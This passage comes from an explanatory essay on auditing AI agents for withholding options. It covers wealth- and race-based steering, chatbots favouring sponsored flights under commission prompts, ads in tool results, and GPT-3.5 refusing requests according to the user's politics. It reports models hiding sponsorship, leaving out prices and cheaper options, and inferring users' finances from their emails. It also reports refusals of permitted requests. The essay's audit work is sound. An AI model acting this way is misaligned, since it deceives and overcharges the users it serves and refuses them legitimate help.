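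The difference was starker when users expressed no price preference. Rich users' recommendations then moved up 36 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking, while poor users' moved down about 2, which could be chance. The agents sent rich users toward more expensive options but treated poor users much like strangers. For doctoral programmes, however, poor users' recommendations moved further from the baseline than rich users' did.

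The baseline comes from only about 200 trials per catalogue, so it is less precise than the measured gaps between rich and poor users. It also isn't a standard of good advice. An agent that knows nothing about a user may suggest cheap flights as a safe guess, and a rich user may be happier with something better. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't tell whether more expensive recommendations harmed anyone, except in the requests with a stated goal.

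One way to find out would be to ask wealthy people to choose from the same 200 flights. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) similarly asks users to judge answers that use a chatbot's memories in different ways, instead of assuming a rule about when personalisation is welcome.

### When the user asks for the cheapest

Requests for the cheapest flight are better evidence of withholding because the user has stated the goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, told Science X that for someone who asks for the cheapest flight, "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal" (*Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*).

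But the same request nearly closed the gap for other models. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8, which had the largest overall gap at $198. The overall figures average all four kinds of request, so most of that $198 presumably comes from users who asked for any flight or for the most comfortable one, the requests for which tailoring is easiest to defend.

When users asked for the most comfortable flight, both groups got more expensive ones, but the poor users' flights were still cheaper. If we take the request literally, the agents withheld some of the most comfortable seats from poor users. A more charitable reading is that few people who ask for comfort want it at any price, and the agents guessed each user's limit.

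Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that some models similarly take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest flight that someone like this user would want. An explicit price limit leaves less room for that interpretation. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself accounts for part of the drop. Fares in the catalogue started at $91, so an agent that obeyed the limit could not produce a gap of more than $109, but gaps near zero are well below that maximum.

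A dollar budget may also protect the user from the seller. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, a buying agent with a secret budget revealed much less than one with a description of the shopper. With the secret budget, estimates of the top price rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar.

### Hiding the user's finances

When the researchers blocked the financial trait, the flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. This shows that the financial information caused the gap, but hiding a real person's finances might not have the same effect.

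Each rich persona had a poor partner with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood. When finances were blocked, the agent had the same information about both, so its recommendations to them could differ only by chance. The blocked version therefore works as an identical-persona control, and it suggests that noise in the flight gaps is no more than about $20. But an agent in this version could still have recommended more expensive flights to executives than to hourly workers. Although jobs and wealth go together among real people, half of the rich personas had low-paid jobs and half of the poor ones had senior jobs, so that difference would not show up in the measured gap.

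Blocking other traits usually left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Without employment information, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model gave more weight to the financial details it still had.

The agents could also work out wealth from emails. With the whole inbox available, the flight gap was about a third as large as with the lookup tool, but it was often larger when the agent could open only two emails. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 with two emails and $91 with all ten, and in 97% of the two-email trials it opened the two about money. Priyanshu and colleagues object to this use of an inbox even if the user ends up with a better flight, because someone who shares email for one purpose hasn't agreed to let an agent use it to guess what they can afford.

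### From average prices to missing options

This audit mainly measures the average price of five recommendations, which doesn't show whether the agent dropped an option. A $20 gap could mean that both users were shown the same four cheap flights and that the rich user's fifth flight cost $100 more.

Even Gemini 2.5 Flash's $208 gap doesn't prove that it withheld the cheapest flight from the rich user. A list of five flights averaging $336 could include the $91 flight if the other four averaged about $397. The rich user would then have seen the cheapest flight, but alongside much more expensive ones they hadn't asked for.

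Some evidence suggests that agents left out cheap flights. Priyanshu and colleagues say that when rich users asked for the cheapest option, the models usually recommended a more expensive one without mentioning the cheaper one, and rarely said they had weighed price against anything else. In one example, a user asked for the most affordable fare, and the agent, after reading three emails about money, recommended a $601 business-class seat although a $91 ticket was available. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

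A direct count would be simple because the catalogue was fixed and every recommendation had an identifying code. For each request for the cheapest flight, an auditor could record whether the five recommendations included the $91 ticket and whether another flight in the catalogue dominated any of them. The researchers have released their test environment, so others can rerun the trials and count.

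## Varying what the agent's side stands to gain

An audit that varies only who the user is can miss an agent that leaves out options because they earn its operator less. Such an agent could treat every kind of user alike and serve all of them badly. To look for this, an auditor can use an *incentive pair*, two tests that match as closely as possible except in what the agent's side stands to gain from a poor answer. There are three ways to build one:

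- Vary what the user is worth to the operator. For example, one persona already buys what the operator sells, and the other owns something cheaper that earns the operator nothing.
- Vary how likely the user seems to notice an omission. One persona mentions having compared prices elsewhere, and the other doesn't.
- Keep the user the same and compare agents whose operators earn money differently, such as from subscriptions or from commissions.

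All three methods can mislead. A user who is worth more to the company may want something different, and a user who seems alert may also seem to have firmer wishes. Two companies that earn money differently usually differ in other ways. Researchers have tried all three on human financial advisers, who have long had the same conflict of interest.

### Clients whose savings suit the adviser

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, varied what clients were worth by giving them different savings. Trained testers made more than 250 visits to advisers in the Boston area, according to Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, and asked how to invest their retirement money. Three of the starting positions show how the design works:

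| What the client has or wants | Good advice | What earns the adviser more |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to chase last year's best returns | Stop | Encouraging it |
| Holds a lot of stock in their own employer | Spread the money | Moving it into funds with fees |
| Holds diversified, low-cost index funds | Keep them | Replacing them with dearer funds |

The third client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio, so an adviser who thought only of the client would have recommended no changes. Advisers still pushed higher-fee funds on such clients, and they encouraged others to chase returns. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50%.

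Clients with opposite needs heard much the same pitch, which is the warning sign here. An auditor who looked only for differences between two clients' recommendations could have missed it.

Critics in the financial planning profession objected that many of the people visited were really salespeople. Most worked for banks and retail brokerages, and the researchers had left out independent advisers and those who charge by the hour, whom they considered too expensive for people with modest savings. The objection is a good reason not to apply the figures to all financial advisers. It weakens the study less as a test of incentives, because incentives should affect salespeople on commission most, and a client who read "financial advisor" on a business card could not easily have known that the person was a salesperson.

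Schoar also reports that advisers with a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, gave better advice than brokers and were less likely to move people out of index funds. This is the third kind of comparison, between advisers under different rules. But if the critics are right about who was in the sample, it includes few visits to fiduciary advisers.

### Customers who might notice

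*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) compares two kinds of life insurance sold in India. *Term insurance* pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while *whole life insurance* combines cover with savings. Whole life insurance was plainly worse for most buyers but paid the seller much more. The table uses one private insurer's prices for a 35-year-old man over ten years and assumes that a customer who buys term insurance puts the money left over into government savings certificates at 8%.

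| | Whole life policy | Term policy plus savings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | 15,140 rupees | 15,140 rupees (3,409 for insurance, 11,731 saved) |
| Paid if he dies | 200,000 rupees, plus up to 16,000 in bonuses | 2,050,000 rupees, plus the savings |
| Value after ten years | 137,782 rupees | 169,942 rupees |

For the same money, the second customer has about ten times the cover and ends up with 23% more cash. The whole life policy is therefore close to a dominated option, except perhaps for people who can't make themselves save. To rule out that exception, testers who needed term insurance told the agent they wanted affordable cover against the risk of an early death.

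One bank that sold policies for another insurer capped the first-year commission at 35% of the premium for whole life insurance and 25% for term. At the premiums in the table, the agent could earn up to about 5,300 rupees on the whole life policy and 850 on the term policy. In the main experiment, only 5% of agents recommended just term insurance to customers who needed it, and 74% recommended just whole life. An earlier version of the study reports that one agent said term insurance was not for women.

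Anagol and colleagues then varied how much the customer seemed to know. Agents were more likely to recommend the wrong product to customers who seemed to know less. This result bears most directly on withholding because it suggests that agents kept the better product from the people least able to ask for it.

To vary competition, testers said they had heard about a type of insurance either from a friend or from another agent they might buy from. Overall, mentioning a rival agent made no important difference. But when customers needed term insurance and believed that whole life was right for them, agents were about 10% more likely to include term in their recommendation if the customer mentioned a rival, usually alongside whole life rather than in place of it.

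The 2013 version of the study presents this as evidence that competition improves advice. That claim no longer appears in the abstract of a 2015 revision by Anagol and colleagues, and the effect should probably be treated as weak. A customer who has visited another agent may also seem better informed, so the test can't fully separate an agent's fear of losing the sale from the fear that the customer will notice bad advice.

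The disclosure result is stronger and more discouraging. From 1 July 2010, the Indian regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on one product, an insurance policy linked to the stock market. Testers visited agents just before and after the change. Afterwards, agents were much less likely to suggest that policy and instead recommended whole life policies, which had higher commissions and no disclosure rule. Schoar says that Germany's requirement for advisers to explain how they earn their money had no noticeable effect, because advisers can easily overwhelm a client with information.

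The 2015 revision adds a survey of agents which suggests that some of the bad advice came from not understanding the products, as well as from commission. Agents who sold policies for a government-owned insurer were 12 percentage points less likely than others to include term insurance. An AI agent could also favour a profitable product or know little about the alternative, and its list of recommendations would look the same in either case.

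Each tester in the Indian study used different scripts on different days, a feature worth copying because it let the researchers compare a tester with himself. They also paid an insurance salesman to receive testers, who didn't know he was reporting whether they kept to the script. Software follows scripts more reliably than human testers do, but an auditor still has to choose a cue that doesn't change the request. The auditor could use "I have already looked at two other sites" to suggest an alert user, but not "I know there is a $91 flight", which would also reveal which option to include.

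### The same client at two kinds of firm

Bhattacharya and colleagues combined a persona pair with a comparison of business models. In 2018 and 2019 they sent male and female testers to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that advise ordinary investors. Each tester posed as a client investing for retirement, with high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and a domestic or international outlook.

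The researchers counted advice as poor if it consisted only of individual risky securities or only of local ones. Either kind of advice exposes the client to risks that bring no extra return, however much risk the client is willing to take.

Securities firms can trade on the stock exchange, so they keep the whole commission on each trade. Financial planning firms have to pass orders to a broker and keep only part of the commission, but they earn money from a wider range of products. The securities firms gave worse advice overall, recommending only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, compared with 25% at the planning firms. But they gave men and women similar advice, while the planning firms were more likely to give poor advice to women than to men, especially to women who seemed confident, comfortable with risk or mainly interested in the local market.

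Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a model in which advisers weigh commission against the risk of losing the client. Poor advice brings in more commission now, but a client who knows enough to recognise it will leave. In a simplified form, poor advice pays when:

extra commission > chance that the client notices × value of keeping the client

Suppose that keeping a client is worth $200 to either kind of firm. The other figures here are also invented.

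| Client | Extra commission | Adviser's guess that the client will notice | Expected loss | Does poor advice pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man at a planning firm | $40 | 30% | $60 | No |
| Woman at a planning firm | $40 | 10% | $20 | Yes |
| Man at a securities firm | $100 | 40% | $80 | Yes |
| Woman at a securities firm | $100 | 35% | $70 | Yes |

Advisers' guesses differ by firm because the firms attract different clients. Planning firms attract people who know little about finance and want detailed help, while securities firms attract people who know a bit more and mainly want to trade. In Hong Kong, women score lower than men on tests of financial knowledge, and in the model, this gap is assumed to be larger among planning firms' clients. An adviser at a securities firm therefore has less reason to guess that a woman knows less than a man.

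The model also explains why confident women did badly at planning firms. An adviser wants to please the client, and a client who seems bold will probably like a bold recommendation. If the adviser also assumes that she won't see what is wrong with the recommendation, nothing deters the adviser from making it.

The gap appeared at only one kind of firm, but it should have appeared at both if advisers simply disliked confident, risk-taking women. This pattern makes the link to incentives a reasonable inference, but the two kinds of firm differ in their clients and service as well as their revenue, and the researchers had no detailed data on commissions for the planners' other products.

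An auditor who tested only the firms with the worst advice would have found no gender gap. In the invented example, the securities firm's commission is large enough to outweigh any risk, so the firm would give both clients poor advice even if it shared the planning firm's low opinion of women. Equal treatment can result from an incentive so strong that it no longer matters who the client is.

Real clients are unlikely to expose any of this. Earlier work that Bhattacharya and colleagues cite found that advisers spend less time with women and offer them fewer products, but that women are more satisfied with their advisers than men are.

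### Telling a chatbot about a sponsor

Researchers can create an AI model's incentive themselves by writing it into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models from seven families. They told each model that it was a flight-booking assistant whose company earned commission from certain airlines, and suggested, but did not require, that it favour those airlines. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

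The user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had two flights to choose from, one of which was sponsored and cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

All the models got the same mild suggestion, and some followed it three times as often as others, so the test measures how easily an operator could turn each one against its users. View from the Wing objected that the test shows only that models follow instructions, but the models differed in how readily they did so. View from the Wing was right that the test is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real users, because the researchers wrote the incentive and no deployed product was involved.

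Telling a model to put the customer first did not always help. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both often recommended the sponsored flight more than before, sometimes in over 90% of trials. These models are now old, but an operator who relies on such an instruction should check that it works.

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's apparent social and economic status by putting clues in the request. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to high-status users 64.1% of the time and to low-status users 48.6%. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight to high-status users more often, by 17.5 points on average. They recommended it to low-status users somewhat less often, though that change could be due to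 chance.

It would be easy to conclude that the models were squeezing more money out of the rich. But a rich user is worth more to the company and also loses less by overpaying, so the status gap fits both greed and a kind of consideration. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues stated the user's wealth and the commission rate in the prompt and fitted this formula:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ[α + β(cₙ − cₛ) ÷ w + γ r cₛ]

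Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ turns the total into a probability. α is the model's general lean toward the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost relative to their wealth, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth. Their response to the commission was less consistent, and for several models it was close to zero.

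Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*, running 100 trials for each combination. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 5 points in either direction. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, presumably because someone with $500 can't buy a ticket that costs over $1,000. From $5,000 to $200,000, the rate rose by about 20 points.

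So the model responded to the suggestion to favour sponsors and to its guess about what the user could afford, but hardly at all to how much the company would earn. A human agent paid 20% would probably behave differently from one paid 1%. An audit that varies only the commission rate could therefore produce a null result even if the model favours sponsors most of the time.

A model can also recommend the expensive flight without hiding the cheap one. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues examined what the models left out. The user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. In 65% of these cases on average, they did not make clear that the flight was sponsored, and in 21% they left out its price. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

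### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also reran the basic experiment on ten newer open-weight models and two of the OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had tested, again writing the incentive into the system prompt. High-status users got the sponsored flight more often on all ten open-weight models, although only three of the gaps were individually statistically significant.

They then added one sentence to the user's request and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

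| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsors | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

Most of the drop may come from telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, rather than from the table, which the paper's title credits. The sentence that worked best combined the two, and the instruction does nearly as well without a table.

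The table is still useful to an auditor. If an agent leaves a cheap flight out of its recommendation but includes it when asked to list everything, the search found the flight and the agent later dropped it. The request to list everything should go in a separate session, since it changes the agent's answer.

None of this protects a user who doesn't know what to ask. When a user described financial trouble and the system prompt promoted payday lenders, both OpenAI models named a payday lender or payday loan in all 100 of their trials.

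Maier and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original figures at first. They used a second model to judge each reply, but in the first attempt it ran out of its word allowance while reasoning, before it reached a verdict. The program recorded "unclear" every time this happened, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. After they fixed this, the rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47% with GPT-4o as judge and 71% with GPT-4o mini. That difference is larger than the average gap between high-status and low-status users in the original study. An auditor should use the same judge for both sides of a pair and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

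### Changing whom the agent works for

An incentive can come from the agent's role as well as from a named sponsor. Wadi and Ma, who ran the coffee-buying experiments in the simulated shop, tested this in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) by keeping the shopping task the same and changing whom the agent acted for. Shopping agents usually avoid products marked "Sponsored". *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in Wadi and Ma's tests avoided these products less when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform.

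The researchers wrote the role into the instructions, so the result is not evidence about any company's product. But assigning this role is closer to ordinary business practice than asking for favouritism. Any travel site could truthfully tell its agent that it works for the site, without meaning to steer anyone. An auditor with access to the system prompt can test for this effect by changing only that line and keeping the user and the catalogue the same.

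### Whether users notice

In the Hong Kong model, a bad adviser holds back for fear that the client will notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often people notice when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. The Princeton researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and, in some conditions, instructed the chatbot to promote them, so the incentive came from the researchers rather than a bookseller.

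| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and the reported score is the average over all participants. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the zeros. Among participants who suspected the persuading chatbot, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

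The labels barely helped. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, which is consistent with the poor record of disclosure by human advisers. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but a chatbot that hid it still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

The two conditions that changed only the order of the books are the best guide to whether users would notice omissions. The chatbot's wording did not reveal the bias, and the detection score was about 3%. A missing book would be even harder to notice than a book listed second. If an AI agent's operator worried only about complaints, it would therefore have little reason to avoid leaving options out.

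It is less clear that the participants lost anything. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that people who had talked to the persuading chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. A real sponsor might pay most to promote books that would not sell on their merits, in which case the loss could be larger.

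### Incentives in deployed products

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues. Pouryousef and colleagues describe an audit by Lurie and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT shows these ads below its answer, separate from the generated text. This makes them easier to recognise than a sales pitch inside the answer, but the answer itself may still leave something out.

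Ads can also reach an agent through the outside tools it uses. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for sending requests and getting results. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed 101,363 open servers that use the protocol and found ads in the results from 226 of them. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored. Most of the ads that the researchers could trace to a server's own operator were unlabelled *affiliate links*, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys.

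These incentives existed before the study. The researchers also ran something close to an incentive pair, since a user who is ready to buy is worth more to a seller. They sent 171 tools a plain query about a topic, then a query on the same topic that showed an intention to buy or asked something narrower. The overlap between the two sets of ads was 0.94 on the Jaccard index when they repeated a query word for word, and 0.40 lower when they changed only the intent.

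That user may also need different links, so legitimate tailoring could explain much of the change. The survey did not check which unpaid options a server left out to make room for ads, or whether an agent passed the ads on to its user. Still, two people who use the same honest agent could get different lists because a tool it relied on carried ads.

Researchers can also study deployed incentives by comparing agents from rival companies. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* let coding agents choose which company's developer kit to build with. Claude chose the kit from Anthropic, its maker, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. Each company gains when its agent favors its kit, but a model may also know its maker's tools best. The preference alone can't show whether it is due to commercial incentives or familiarity.

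When told that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched to it, while Claude kept choosing Anthropic's at about the same rate. Familiarity with a tool doesn't obviously explain why Claude ignored the advice, but ignoring it doesn't prove a commercial motive either. A user who asked only one of these agents would probably hear little about the other company's products.

Free and paid accounts would make a natural incentive pair, since subscribers bring in money directly and free users may bring it in through ads. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared three OpenAI models that represented different levels of access, including GPT-4o, which free users had until February 2026, and the paid "thinking" version of GPT-5.2. In March 2026, Scherr generated 1,320 answers to health questions. The newer models gave longer and more readable answers in a colder tone, and an automated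 classifier rated them as more biased.

Scherr wrote no commercial incentive into the instructions and did not test deployed accounts. Scherr collected the answers through OpenAI's API, using a custom system prompt, and GPT-4o was by then no longer available in the free tier. The differences could simply be between an older model and newer ones. The bias scores also look doubtful, because the classifier gave answers on subjects such as fitness and diabetes an average religious bias score of 0.65 out of 1.

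The study came close to measuring options, because every answer had to recommend three websites, but Scherr did not analyse the recommendations. Comparing the options presented to free and paid users would need real accounts of both kinds, the same requests sent at the same time, and a count of the options against a benchmark list. The comparison should also allow for cost, since free users may see fewer options only because the operator gives them a cheaper model.

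Operators have better evidence than any outsider, but usually not in a form that shows whether an agent withholds options when its side stands to gain. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel agents for commission steering, explains that companies judge changes to their agents by A/B tests that record whether the traveller booked. If the traveller books, the test counts a success whether the agent's message steered them to an unsuitable hotel with a high commission or found them a better one. An operator could tell the two apart by running the same requests through its agent with and without the commission data and counting the suitable hotels that disappear when the agent has the data.

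## Options offered by stated race, nationality or affiliation

Tests of AI models most closely resemble the human audits in housing, where researchers in both cases ask about places to live and vary who is looking. In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) carried out apparently the first such audit of a language model. They made 168,000 requests to GPT-4 about renting or buying in the ten largest American cities where white residents are a minority. The requests varied the home seeker's race, sexuality, gender, family status and source of income.

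GPT-4 steered home seekers by race, sending minorities toward neighbourhoods with lower scores on an *opportunity index*, which combines figures such as income, unemployment and home ownership. When users didn't state their race, its suggestions were closest to those it gave white people. Liu and colleagues call this "default whiteness". Kantharuban and colleagues found a similar pattern when chatbots recommended universities.

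### Seven models in four cities

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, repeated the exercise with seven models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. All four researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. Each prompt told the model that it was an estate agent advising a homebuyer from out of state, and asked for five suitable zip codes. The buyer was black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. The prompts came with three levels of context:

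- nothing beyond the city and the buyer's race, if stated
- one of four sets of wishes, such as a quiet area with good schools, or a fixed budget and a commute of up to 30 minutes
- the same wishes, plus an instruction to infer the buyer's priorities first and use them

The prompt therefore had nine versions, one without wishes and two for each set of wishes. Combining these with four identities and four cities, and running each combination 20 times, gave 2,880 runs per model and 20,160 in all.

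For each identity, Samad and colleagues calculated a zip code's *probability of recommendation*, its share of all the recommendations the model made. They then measured whether a model recommended a zip code more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race. Their measure, Spearman's correlation, compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of zip codes and d is the difference between a zip code's two ranks. Suppose a model gives black buyers five zip codes that are 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 5% black. If it recommends the first most often, the second next most often and so on, ρ is 1. If it swaps the first two, ρ is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 120, or 0.9.

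The table counts the statistically significant correlations in their results. Each group of buyers could have at most 28 at each level of context, one for each model in each city.

| Buyer | Zip codes favoured | No wishes | Wishes | Wishes and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | More black residents | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| | Fewer black residents | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hispanic | More Hispanic residents | 5 | 1 | 1 |
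| | Fewer Hispanic residents | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| White | More white residents | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| | Fewer white residents | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the buyer's wishes raised the total from 18 to 25, although the Los Angeles figure fell. Samad and colleagues conclude that models steer more when they have more to interpret, because they can interpret the same wish differently depending on the buyer's race.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because the number of correlations toward the buyer's own group was 17 both with and without wishes. The whole increase came from models that sent buyers away from their own group. With wishes, models sent White buyers to whiter areas more often and Hispanic buyers to Hispanic areas less often. Both changes would follow if a wish for good schools and safety led models to suggest whiter areas to everyone. The results with wishes also pool four times as many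 runs, so a weak correlation is more likely to reach significance.

A result from Chicago is better evidence of unequal treatment because it compares buyers who wanted the same things: four bedrooms, good schools, nearby parks and a strong sense of safety for a family with two small children. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended majority-black zip codes on the South Side to the black buyers, and many of these had low opportunity scores. The models recommended mainly the North Side to white and Hispanic buyers and to those of no stated race.

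The request with a budget and a commuting limit produced little steering except in Houston. An explicit price limit had a similar effect in Priyanshu and colleagues' tests of wealth.

The Houston results differed from the pattern in other ways too. When buyers stated no wishes, one model steered black buyers toward black areas. When they stated wishes, two models steered black buyers away from those areas. When models inferred buyers' priorities, none steered black buyers toward or away from black areas, but some steered black and Hispanic buyers toward whiter zip codes. Models steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas in all three conditions. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the link between race and place in Houston, but they did not test this. An audit of Houston alone would have given a very different view of these models from an audit of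 Los Angeles alone.

### How far to trust the correlations

With 252 possible correlations and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, chance alone would produce about 13 significant results. Samad and colleagues found 63, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But they do not report correcting for the number of comparisons, and a single result with a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

Some of the largest correlations also rest on very few zip codes. The highest was 0.90, for black buyers in Los Angeles with Mistral Large. With a p-value of 0.002, a correlation that high would correspond to a sample of about eight zip codes.

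A bigger problem is that each correlation describes one group of buyers rather than comparing two. A model that sends white buyers to white areas may be sending everyone there. The measure can also miss extreme steering. If a model always sent black buyers to one set of five zip codes and white buyers to another, each zip code within a set would appear equally often, leaving no differences in frequency to correlate. In some cities, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave white buyers so few different zip codes that the researchers could not calculate a correlation.

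The audit tested GPT-4o, Grok 2 and other models of that generation, all now old. The models had no web access, and the prompts stated the buyer's race, which real buyers seldom do. Every answer had to contain five zip codes, so the audit could not have detected shorter lists for some buyers, the main disparity in HUD's 2012 study. Because the answers listed zip codes rather than homes, the audit also had no list of available homes to compare them with, and could not identify a withheld home.

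### When the list of homes is fixed

In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) invented 150 New York renters and paired each with 120 real listings. Forty met the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commuting time, and the other 80 narrowly missed one. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then chose five listings at a time. The request came with no name, a white-sounding name, a black-sounding name, or a note that the renter had a housing voucher.

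Identity had no significant effect in 47 of 48 comparisons after correction, or in any of 105 further comparisons of the neighbourhoods where the recommended homes stood. No model refused a request. Lo writes that the study could reliably detect only differences in rent above about $350 a month. It was probably more precise than that, because a difference of $17 had a p-value of 0.25, which implies a margin of error of around $30.

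The one exception was that Claude Opus 5 recommended homes about $28 a month cheaper to voucher holders, which could be sensible tailoring. Lo declined to call it bias, partly because the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs and, under a rule set in advance, effects that small didn't count. That rule is too strict, since averaging over many runs reduces the noise but leaves a real effect intact.

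Lo's result does not contradict the steering studies, because Lo did not test the same choice. Samad and colleagues let the models decide where to look, while Lo's models could only choose from a list. But the two studies also used different models and cues. Tonneau and colleagues found that names are a weak cue, so Lo's models may have treated the names alike because they did not link them to race. To settle the question, Lo proposes testing the models on the same renters with a fixed list, a searchable index and an open-ended request.

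Renters in every group missed out on cheaper suitable homes. In a separate test, Lo changed one sentence in the request so that rent mattered most instead of commuting time. GPT-5.6 Luna followed the new preference, recommending homes that were $646 a month cheaper and 12 minutes further away. These homes still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable homes on the list, and an exact instruction to minimise rent made no meaningful difference.

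The length of the list did matter. Lo removed every unsuitable home, told GPT-5.6 Luna to minimise rent, and varied the number of homes on the list.

| Homes on the list | Answers that included the cheapest | Extra rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7% | $111 |
| 20 | 72.4% | $356 |
| 40 | 57.1% | $465 |
| 80 | 53.5% | $419 |

If two testers give a model like this a list of 80 homes, it will often, by chance, offer the cheapest home to only one of them. An auditor can reduce that noise by using a shorter list.

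In the main test, 39% of GPT-5.6 Luna's recommendations were dominated options, based on rent, commuting time and bedrooms alone. The better listing, which the model had also seen, was typically $900 a month cheaper. A renter might still prefer the more expensive flat for its light or its landlord, which the data did not cover. The share of dominated recommendations also depends on the mix of listings, and ranged from 18% to 51% when Lo changed that mix. The dollar figures come from an expensive part of the market, where the median rent was 1.76 times what recent unsubsidised movers in New York paid.

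### Refusals by politics and football team

Tests that vary a user's affiliation, such as employer, party, religion, nationality or profession, have mostly measured refusals or answer quality. They show less about which options an agent leaves out.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, measured how often GPT-3.5 refused requests from simulated users. The users introduced themselves and then asked for something the model sometimes refused, such as an argument for nationalising major industries. The table shows how often it refused to defend a political position.

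| Position requested | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

The model apparently responded as if people want to hear only their own side. This is hard to defend as tailoring, because the user had asked for the other side, perhaps to prepare for a debate.

Some users mentioned only the American football team they supported. The more conservative a team's fans are in real life, the more GPT-3.5's refusals resembled those it gave to conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers got more refusals for every kind of request.

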